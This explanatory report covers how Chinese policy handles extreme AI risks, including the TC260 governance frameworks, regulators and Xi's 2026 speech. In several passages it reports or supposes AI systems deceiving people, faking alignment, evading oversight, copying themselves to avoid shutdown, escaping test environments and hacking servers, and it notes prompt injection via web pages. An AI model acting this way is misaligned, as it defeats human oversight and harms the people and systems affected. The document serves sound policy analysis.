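# Extreme AI Risks in Chinese Policy and the Regulation of Frontier Models

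## What is an extreme AI risk, and who makes AI rules in China?

An extreme AI risk is a risk of catastrophic harm, either because people misuse an AI system or because they lose control over it. Since 2023, Chinese official documents have come to mention both dangers. China has also written many AI rules in that time, but they deal mainly with services open to the public and the text, images and audio those services produce. No Chinese law yet sets duties specifically for the most capable models. Whether concern about extreme risks leads to duties for developers depends partly on the technology and partly on China's legal system, in which many official documents about AI are not legally binding.

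### Frontier models and what could go wrong

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and translating contracts. Most people use such models as chatbots. Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

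Some developers keep a model's trained parameters, or "weights", on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many writers call them "open-source", which is a looser term.

Discussions of catastrophe usually concern frontier models because new capabilities tend to appear in them first. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judged the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing. The subject is contested well beyond China. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) notes that AI scientists disagree about how likely such outcomes are and when they might occur, and that some policy specialists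 consider the topic a distraction from harms AI already causes.

Three kinds of harm come up again and again in the Chinese debate.

The most familiar extreme risk is a large-scale cyberattack. Suppose a moderately skilled criminal group uses a model to find an unknown flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, has the model write the attack code, and shuts down all the hospitals in one night. According to an essay from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated attacks and speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities.

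CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, someone with some laboratory training who is trying to make a nerve agent might ask a model, step by step, why the last attempt failed. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks. The worry is that a model could provide the patient, expert help that most people who tried and failed were missing.

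In a loss of control, an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, an agent told to keep a long computation running might work out that its operators plan to shut it down, copy itself to machines they do not know about, and carry on. The main difference from misuse is that nobody has to be malicious. An ordinary malfunction does not qualify, because the operators can still switch the program off. No loss-of-control catastrophe has happened, but Singer and colleagues point to reports from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or got around oversight.

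China's first AI rules did not target extreme risks. According to Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (synthetic faces and voices) in the year or so after September 2021. Providers had to carry out "safety/security evaluations" meant to prevent the online spread of politically sensitive material and material that infringed people's rights.

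Rules for chatbots kept that emphasis. A 2024 technical document on generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and wrong answers about China's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the later national standard, which lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The standard also requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month.

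An inspector can assess forbidden content fairly well by sampling a chatbot's answers, because that content does harm when the public sees it. An extreme risk comes from what a model can help someone do, possibly in private or inside the developer's laboratory before any release. A model could answer questions about Chinese history faultlessly even if nobody had checked how much information it can provide about pathogens.

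### The word *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". An accident, a hack and a politically unwelcome statement can all count as failures of *anquan*. Readers can therefore infer very little from the phrase "AI *anquan*" in a title about which of these problems the text addresses.

Official warnings in the spring of 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, covered all of these senses. According to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research group Concordia AI, the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread what its user wanted, which would be an accident. It also warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security added that the agent could spread misinformation.

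Decoding China's *Security* explains that in official usage, state security means above all protecting the Communist Party's ruling position against threats at home and abroad. In an interview with the China Media Project after the Party's July 2024 plenum, Sheehan said that Party statements on AI *anquan* used to refer mostly to ideology, political stability and content, but that over the previous year the usage had moved closer to what Western researchers mean by "AI safety".

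Analysts disagree about how far it has moved. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an "AI *anquan* commitment", which some foreign analysts read as a sign of shared concern about catastrophic risk. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standard with socialist values at the top, and that the word probably has the same meaning in both documents. The objection is fair but does not settle the question, because a company can hold both concerns and use the same word for each.

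The more reliable way to tell what the word means is to read the text around it. Sheehan does this with the decision of the Third Plenum, a Party leadership meeting in July 2024, which called for oversight of AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on public safety that first covers food, drugs and biosafety, and it directly follows cybersecurity, while AI-generated content is in a different section. He concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though the decision does not specify which ones.

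### Which documents bind a company

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks legal texts by authority. Laws rank above regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, which rank above rules from individual ministries and agencies. All three bind companies. A separate statute governs technical standards, and neither statute covers guidance or Party documents.

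| Document | Who issues it | Effect on a company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council, by an order that the premier signs | Binding | Network data security regulations (2024) |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and certain other central agencies, alone or jointly | Binding, but new duties need a basis higher up | Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) |
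| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body that it authorises | Binding | Labels for AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration | Voluntary, unless a rule invokes it | Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) |
| Guidance framework | Expert and standards bodies | No duty | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Party decision or leader's speech | The Party leadership | No duty by itself | Third Plenum decision (2024) |

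Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, provides grounds for it. The CAC therefore cannot create a licence for powerful models on its own initiative. It needs a basis in an existing law or State Council measure, or must wait for a new one. Under Article 92, when a matter falls within the authority of several departments, as frontier AI does, they must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation.

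The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires companies to implement mandatory standards and bans anyone from making, selling, importing or providing products or services that don't meet them. The state may set these standards to protect life, health, property and national security, among other things, so the law already allows for a mandatory standard on extreme AI risks.

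The same law only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards, but these can still bind companies in two ways. A company that publicly declares it follows a standard must meet it, and is liable under civil law if it does not. A regulator can also use a recommended standard to decide whether to grant an approval that companies need. The standard with the 2,000 test questions is formally only recommended, but China Media Project reports that developers have to meet it to get a model through the CAC's filing process.

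Guidance ranks lower still, and the main example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that has appeared in three versions since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that it is not binding, but they expect Chinese institutions to turn it into standards and regulatory tools faster than American institutions would with comparable guidance. They have some evidence for this, since the first version came out in September 2024 and by January 2025 its drafters had published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out.

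Party decisions and leaders' speeches have no place in the Legislation Law's order of authority. The Third Plenum decision called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version, but this is not a rule that a company can break. It is addressed to officials, who read it as direction for their own work. Such texts can support little more than tentative forecasts about regulation. For example, after the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making circle, held a study session on AI in April 2025, AI Safety in China pointed to a phrase in the official summary about monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and suggested that new standards or regulations might now come faster.

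### The bodies and their roles

The CAC is the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI. It issues departmental rules and runs the security assessment and filing that certain public AI services must complete. It is an arm of the Party as much as of the state, though sources differ on which Party body it sits under. China Media Project places it directly under the Central Propaganda Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on AI talks between China and the United States, places it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and adds that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. Asia Society's version is more precise, and Zhuang's two posts explain the confusion.

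Much of the CAC's influence on AI runs through TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* lists the committee under the Standardization Administration of China, the state's standards office, but the CAC guides its work on AI. When version 2.0 appeared in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC had slowed down on new binding rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Some new binding rules have still appeared. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a 2026 regulation on AI companions, which again applies to services for the public. Although TC260 is a state committee, outsiders do much of the drafting, and Alibaba and Huawei both contributed to version 2.0 of the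 framework.

CNCERT, the computer emergency team, co-published that version. CNCERT dates from 2001 and warns of and responds to cyber threats. Cyber Policy Portal's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as non-governmental and non-profit, yet classes it as a state body. Sheehan and Singer list it as an organisation under the CAC, so "state body" is the better description.

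Two economic ministries also have a lot of influence over AI rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. Its state research institute, CAICT, advises on policy and tests AI models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports on its latest round of tests. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, steers investment and computing infrastructure. It has gained influence over AI policy, according to Asia Society, but it is not mainly a technical agency and does not concentrate on frontier model safety.

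Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-affiliated research institute that publishes technical safety research and policy papers. It has no regulatory power.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions rather than a government agency. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. It represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes and advises the government, but it does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim to government backing credible, but they consider its exact relationship to the state unclear.

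Concordia AI is a Beijing research group, independent of the state, that connects Chinese and foreign safety specialists. In 2025 it wrote a risk management framework for frontier models with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The archive of its *AI Safety in China* shows that it also publishes a yearly survey of the field and runs its own risk monitoring of frontier models. Much of what English readers know about this subject comes through Concordia AI. Its reports of what documents contain are valuable, but its purpose is to promote AI safety, which may influence its judgements of how much a document matters.

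The police, the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces also have interests in frontier AI, but they disclose less about their work. Asia Society concludes that no single Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority across all the fields they affect. The CAC decides which public services pass its filing process, while institutes such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which cannot give developers orders, have much of the expertise to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

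## How did catastrophic risks enter Chinese policy, and how much weight do they carry?

Concern about catastrophic AI risks entered Chinese policy through scientists and diplomats before regulators took it up. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Diplomats took it up in 2023, technical standards drafters in 2024, and the Party leadership soon after. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about preventing a loss of control over AI. The people raising the issue have become more senior, but none of their statements imposes an enforceable duty on developers, and analysts disagree about how much the change in language means.

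### The first official texts

In October 2023, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's position to other governments, which called for AI to remain under human control. On 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

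Neither text binds companies. Bletchley probably mattered more for its effect on the debate inside China. Senior Chinese figures attended the summit, and others signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, released the same year by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. According to Singer and colleagues, their involvement made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though it ranked below economic growth.

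Within four months of Bletchley, similar concerns appeared in a document written for companies. On 11 October 2023, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 had published a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). Its general provisions told providers to assess their services, submit the results and obey other laws, but did not mention weapons or self-replicating AI. The final version, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), published on 29 February, added that providers should watch for long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also added that they should pay particular attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

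TC260 wrote this sentence with *ying* (应, "should" or "shall"), which it uses for requirements, rather than *yi* (宜), which it uses for recommendations. In practice, though, the sentence requires very little. To register a public service, a provider must assess itself clause by clause and submit a report, but the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8 of the document, and the new sentence is in chapter 4. The 31 risks that the test questions must cover do not include weapons or self-replication, so a provider could complete the assessment without finding out whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent.

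In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which publishes national standards, issued *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) as the successor to the technical document. The new standard took effect that November. It keeps the 31 risks and the banks of test questions, but it drops the chapter of general provisions and, with it, the sentence about deception, self-replication and weapons.

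SAMR gives no reason for the cut. The drafters may have removed the chapter because it contained nothing to assess. By then TC260 also had another place for such risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose first version in September 2024 raised the possibility that AI might one day compete with humans for control. Extreme risks now get less coverage than before in the standard that developers work through to register a chatbot, and more in voluntary guidance.

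The Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which called for oversight of AI *anquan*, came from a far higher level but was much less specific. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article also by Singer and colleagues, reports that many observers took the call as a hint that China would set up its own AI safety institute to test frontier models. In February 2025 the leadership also added AI to the national emergency plan, which covers emergencies such as earthquakes and epidemics. The plan lists what officials should prepare for but places no duties on developers.

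### The founding of CnAISDA

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models. A group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart that could talk to them, and in February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The association took a different form from the institute that observers had expected.

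Its best-known members have long had access to the government. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. The founding document, as AI Frontiers quotes it, calls for international cooperation to keep AI from terrorist organisations and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. This language was more explicit than anything the Party leadership had published at the time.

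The association had few means of acting on it. It shares an address and telephone number with Tsinghua University, and in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Singer and colleagues attribute this design to political convenience. The government did not have to choose among institutions with competing claims to expertise, and China could take part in international talks on frontier AI without imposing requirements that might slow its own developers. They also suggest that one member, CCID, a research centre under the industry ministry with little previous connection to AI safety, may be there to represent industry.

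Official backing became public in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues think the government wanted a place in global discussions more than it wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. If they are right, the association shows that experts who worry about such risks have official standing in China, but is only weak evidence that the leadership shares their worry.

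### From the Politburo to Xi's speech

In June 2025, two months after the Politburo's study session on AI, Singer and colleagues proposed treating July's World AI Conference, China's main AI event, held every year in Shanghai, as an early test of the association's influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety there, and whether concrete commitments followed.

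The results were mixed. The association hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety. Premier Li Qiang argued in his opening remarks that humanity should always control AI, but Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found his main messages very similar to those of the year before.

The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full. Its 13 proposals include risk assessments, emergency response, shared platforms for safety testing, a global system for exchanging threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Specialists in extreme risks also ask for these measures. But the plan came out in the name of the conference rather than the central government, and Concordia AI points out that it names no government body to carry it out.

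Xi's own language changed in 2026. In January, he raised the danger of losing control while discussing future technologies in general at a Politburo study session, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank. His speech in Shanghai on 17 July contains his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. Arcesati's account appears in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments that a Stanford University project published after that year's conference.

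In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) addressed four points to other countries. In the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end of the speech, he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to "forestall loss of control".

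The first passage mostly repeated earlier language. Its call for human control goes back to the 2023 initiative, and its list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response comes from the Politburo session of April 2025. The second passage was new. Chinese officials have long used *kekong* (可控, "controllable") for many things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. *Shikong* (失控, "out of control") is much narrower, and Arcesati thinks it probably means AI systems that run amok.

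She finds another clue in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. But she thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worry of safety researchers abroad about AI pursuing its own goals.

The rest of the speech put more emphasis on development than on extreme risks. Xi's first point was about openness and growth, and he described the five-year plan that began in 2026 as a blueprint for economic and social development. For China's part, he promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, new centres for cooperation on AI applications, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He made no comparable promise about extreme risks. In the passage on keeping AI under human control, he also asked countries to oppose the overuse of national security arguments in AI, a longstanding Chinese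 complaint about American export controls.

In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September 2026. China is still several steps away from passing such a law.

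### Scientists, summits and incidents

There is stronger evidence that experts who worry about catastrophic risks had access to Chinese leaders than that they changed anyone's mind. The clearest case is Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. Three months later he warned at the Shanghai conference that once AI directs its own training, it could develop beyond what humans can predict and control. Concordia AI notes that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before, and the public record does not show whether he raised them with the Politburo.

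Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate well known for warning about the dangers of AI, had similar access. During his visit in July 2025, he met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and later a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official summaries, the participants discussed safety and human control. The summaries do not include which dangers Hinton described, but Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches that week.

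The best evidence that foreign summits influenced Chinese policy concerns the founding of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, conclude that the Bletchley summit and the institutes that followed it prompted Chinese experts to build a counterpart. For TC260's technical document, the only evidence is timing. The sentence on deception and weapons is missing from the committee's draft, which came three weeks before the Bletchley summit, but appears in the final version, which came four months after it. The summit may have prompted the change, but so may the comments TC260 had invited on its draft, or one of the Chinese laboratories that helped write the document.

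By 2026 Chinese officials also had events to react to, and China's own models were more capable. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's collection that while Chinese models lagged behind, Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. She sees Beijing becoming more proactive now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Her explanation fits the dates well, but no official has given this reason.

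The most direct official reaction to a new capability came from the security services. In an article of 13 September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. He called for stronger AI *anquan* across the board. Chen was clearly worried about a large-scale cyberattack, but the threat he described was hostile actors using a foreign model. A government can respond to that threat by strengthening its defences without restraining its own developers.

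Incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments bear more directly on loss of control. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, The Straits Times reports. Neither event can explain what Xi said on 17 July, because OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became known only after his speech and the British test came later still. But they make the subject harder to drop, and because the second involved a Chinese model, officials in Beijing can no longer treat loss of control as a problem only for American laboratories.

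### Is Beijing serious?

Sceptics can point to a ranking by CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry. Its November 2025 report on AI safety ranks which risks to tackle first by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China summarises the result as follows:

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
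| High | Severe risks already present in current systems (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Extremely severe, but unlikely in the near term, with immature technology |
| Low | Risks in fields still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited reach | Little harm so far |

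CAICT thus ranked the possible loss of human control over AI below chatbots that leak customer data, though it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking follows from its premises, but these are weak because waiting until an irreversible harm is likely may leave no time to prepare. Under the same scheme, the ranking should change with events. Models that escape test environments make a loss of control look more likely and the technology more mature, so CAICT could give this risk a higher priority in a later report without changing its method.

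In the same report, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests and found that foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT also left out CBRN misuse, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about it in a speech four months earlier.

On 27 November the State Council's information office published a still narrower document, a white paper on arms control. It described risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI. According to AI Safety in China, this was probably the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with such chemicals.

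The omission of biology is striking because many specialists consider it the most worrying part of CBRN misuse. According to the newsletter, the drafters may have wanted to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese government bodies have mentioned AI-related biological and nuclear risks elsewhere, so the white paper doesn't prove that Beijing ignores them. But it does suggest that in late 2025 diplomatic convenience could decide which catastrophic risks a central government document included.

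Asia Society contributors who attended the 2026 conference in Shanghai came away with different impressions, which they describe in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to the regulators defined safety as security and control over information, and paid comparatively little attention to CBRN misuse. He adds that laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were taking more interest in it. He expects proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Chinese regulators, and thinks that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects.

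Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and reports that a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Triolo sees a growing network of laboratories, standards bodies and research institutes with the skills to evaluate frontier models. He thinks foreigners who kept asking when China would found a single safety institute were asking the wrong question.

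The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin's evidence comes from private conversations about what regulators and laboratories do from day to day, while Triolo was looking at the research institutes and the top leader. Both could be right if experts are now concerned about extreme risks and the leadership raises them in speeches, but the officials in between have not yet changed their routine work. That would also fit what happened to the sentence in TC260's 2024 document, which experts added but which never became something a company had to test.

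The best argument against the sceptics is that AI safety has recently moved from expert proposals into Xi's own speeches. In November 2025 experts working under the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. AI Safety in China observed at the time that the official summaries of the forum's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Eight months later Xi discussed human control of AI in a keynote speech to an international audience, and officials take direction from such speeches. Lu notes that safety used to come last in leaders' remarks on AI, if it came up at all, and that Xi had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier.

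There are also signs of practical work, mainly on AI agents. In May 2026, two months before the speech, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. Graylin's description of regulators is probably accurate about their main work, but it omits this early effort. The guidelines cover products that companies are selling now, which may be why loss of control appeared there sooner than in rules about the models themselves.

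Even if China's leaders are sincere, they may mean something different from what foreign specialists understand. Arcesati points to an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before Xi's speech. It treats human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, and focuses less on a superintelligent machine that threatens human survival. Foreign policy is another motive. Lu thinks that a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' fears, and she leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

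The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders now regard loss of control as a real danger and are willing to say so, and that officials have started to act on it for AI agents. It does not show that they would accept slower development to reduce the risk. That question will be easier to settle once it is clear whether Xi's speech leads to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicts in DigiChina's collection.

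## What do the three AI Safety Governance Frameworks say about extreme risks?

Two months after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Each version pairs risks with countermeasures and adds guidelines for the people who build and use AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the passages on extreme risks grew from a few lines about a distant future into descriptions of what models have already done. The countermeasures developed less evenly, and range from steps a company could take this month to aims that nobody yet knows how to achieve.

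### Authors and legal force

TC260 led the work on its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The computer emergency team CNCERT convened the drafters of version 2.0, which the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, classes as a "technical document" of TC260. TC260 convened the drafters of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), Xinhua's online release notice, they included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, 26 institutes, universities and companies took part.

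| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Convenor of the drafters | TC260 | CNCERT | TC260 |
| Main reason for writing it | To carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative | Better reasoning models and small open-weight models | AI agents, automated cyberattacks, signs of AI improving itself |
| Families of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three |
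| Principle on preventing loss of control | No | Yes | Yes |

"Inherent" risks come from flaws in the technology, "application" risks come from how people use it, and "derivative" risks are its wider effects on society. Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to version 1.0, but TC260's text has only the first two.

None of the versions is binding, though press reports can make them sound binding. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits the Chinese government with drafting version 2.0, and *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) says an appendix to that version "mandates" ultimate human control.

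In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives a better description of version 3.0, calling it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. An inspector enforcing another rule may therefore expect a company to know its contents.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese officials and developers, because the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and because version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. They weighed this against the official English translation and the calls for international cooperation, which suggest a mainly foreign audience. Version 3.0 has been presented to both audiences. TC260 launched it at the same annual event,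 and a day later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

Version 1.0 ends its list of risks with the most extreme scenario. TC260 wrote that, as AI develops quickly, systems might acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Researchers who worry about such a sequence usually reason that money and computing power help with almost any goal, and that a copy on another machine would survive if someone deleted the original. A system could take all the other steps without becoming self-aware.

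TC260 classed this scenario as an ethical risk and put it right after an entry about changing views on employment, fertility and education.

Version 2.0 kept the sequence almost unchanged but added a new cause at the start. In the translation that Jiang quotes, AI may experience "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" and then start to acquire resources and copy itself. If capabilities grow gradually, regulators can hope to see milder forms of the problem first and tighten the rules as they go, but a sudden leap could deprive them of that warning. Version 2.0 also moved the scenario from ethics to the new family of derivative risks.

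Expert commentary on the new version put more weight on human survival. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang reports that Wang described the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, and gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples.

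Hong overstates what version 2.0 added, because version 1.0 already covered both examples. A commentary on a regulator's website is also not the regulator's own position, and Sheehan and Singer warn that such explainers are an imperfect guide to future rules. Still, the CAC chose to publish an interpretation in which human survival is at stake.

By September 2026, TC260 was treating part of the problem as already under way. In the preface to version 3.0, it wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to optimise and recursively improve itself. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps build a better one, which is in turn better at building the next. TC260 added that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It did not say how much of the process still depends on human researchers, which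 greatly affects how alarming the tendency is.

This passage is probably new to the framework, since neither Jiang nor Sheehan and Singer mention self-improvement in their accounts of version 2.0. Earlier versions of the concern appeared in TC260's technical document of February 2024 and Zheng Nanning's speech at the 2025 Shanghai conference.

The opening statement of aims contains another likely addition, a call for active study of consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. The corresponding statement in version 1.0 has most of the same aims but not this one. The new clause does little more than officially acknowledge that such norms do not yet exist. It does not specify who should study them, whether they would apply to companies or to governments, or what they might contain.

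### Weapons and cyberattacks

In version 1.0, TC260 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covered cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. It did not list radiological weapons, the R in CBRN.

Version 2.0 added an explanation of how extremists or terrorists might exploit AI systems to get this knowledge. Developers often train models on very broad datasets, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and use what they find to answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training takes in knowledge with both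 civilian and military uses.

The frameworks describe this danger as a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", meaning that people fail to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, not that a model escapes its operators. Counting how often "loss of control" appears in the frameworks will therefore overestimate how much they deal with runaway AI.

The preface to version 3.0 puts cyberattacks first, and does not mention weapons of mass destruction. TC260 wrote there that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent. The body of the text lists three cybersecurity risks: attackers can now launch complex operations by typing instructions in ordinary language, defences that rely on fixed rules may fail against attacks that adapt, and attacks may occur that no human ordered.

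TC260 describes in general terms how an agent with a legitimate task could overstep the rules, form an intention to attack on its own and carry it out. As a hypothetical example, an agent told to collect figures for a company report might find that the server holding them is locked and break in through a software flaw, where an employee would ask for access. At worst, TC260 says, such behavior could cause a large-scale incident without any warning. In support, it cites research and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks, broke out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

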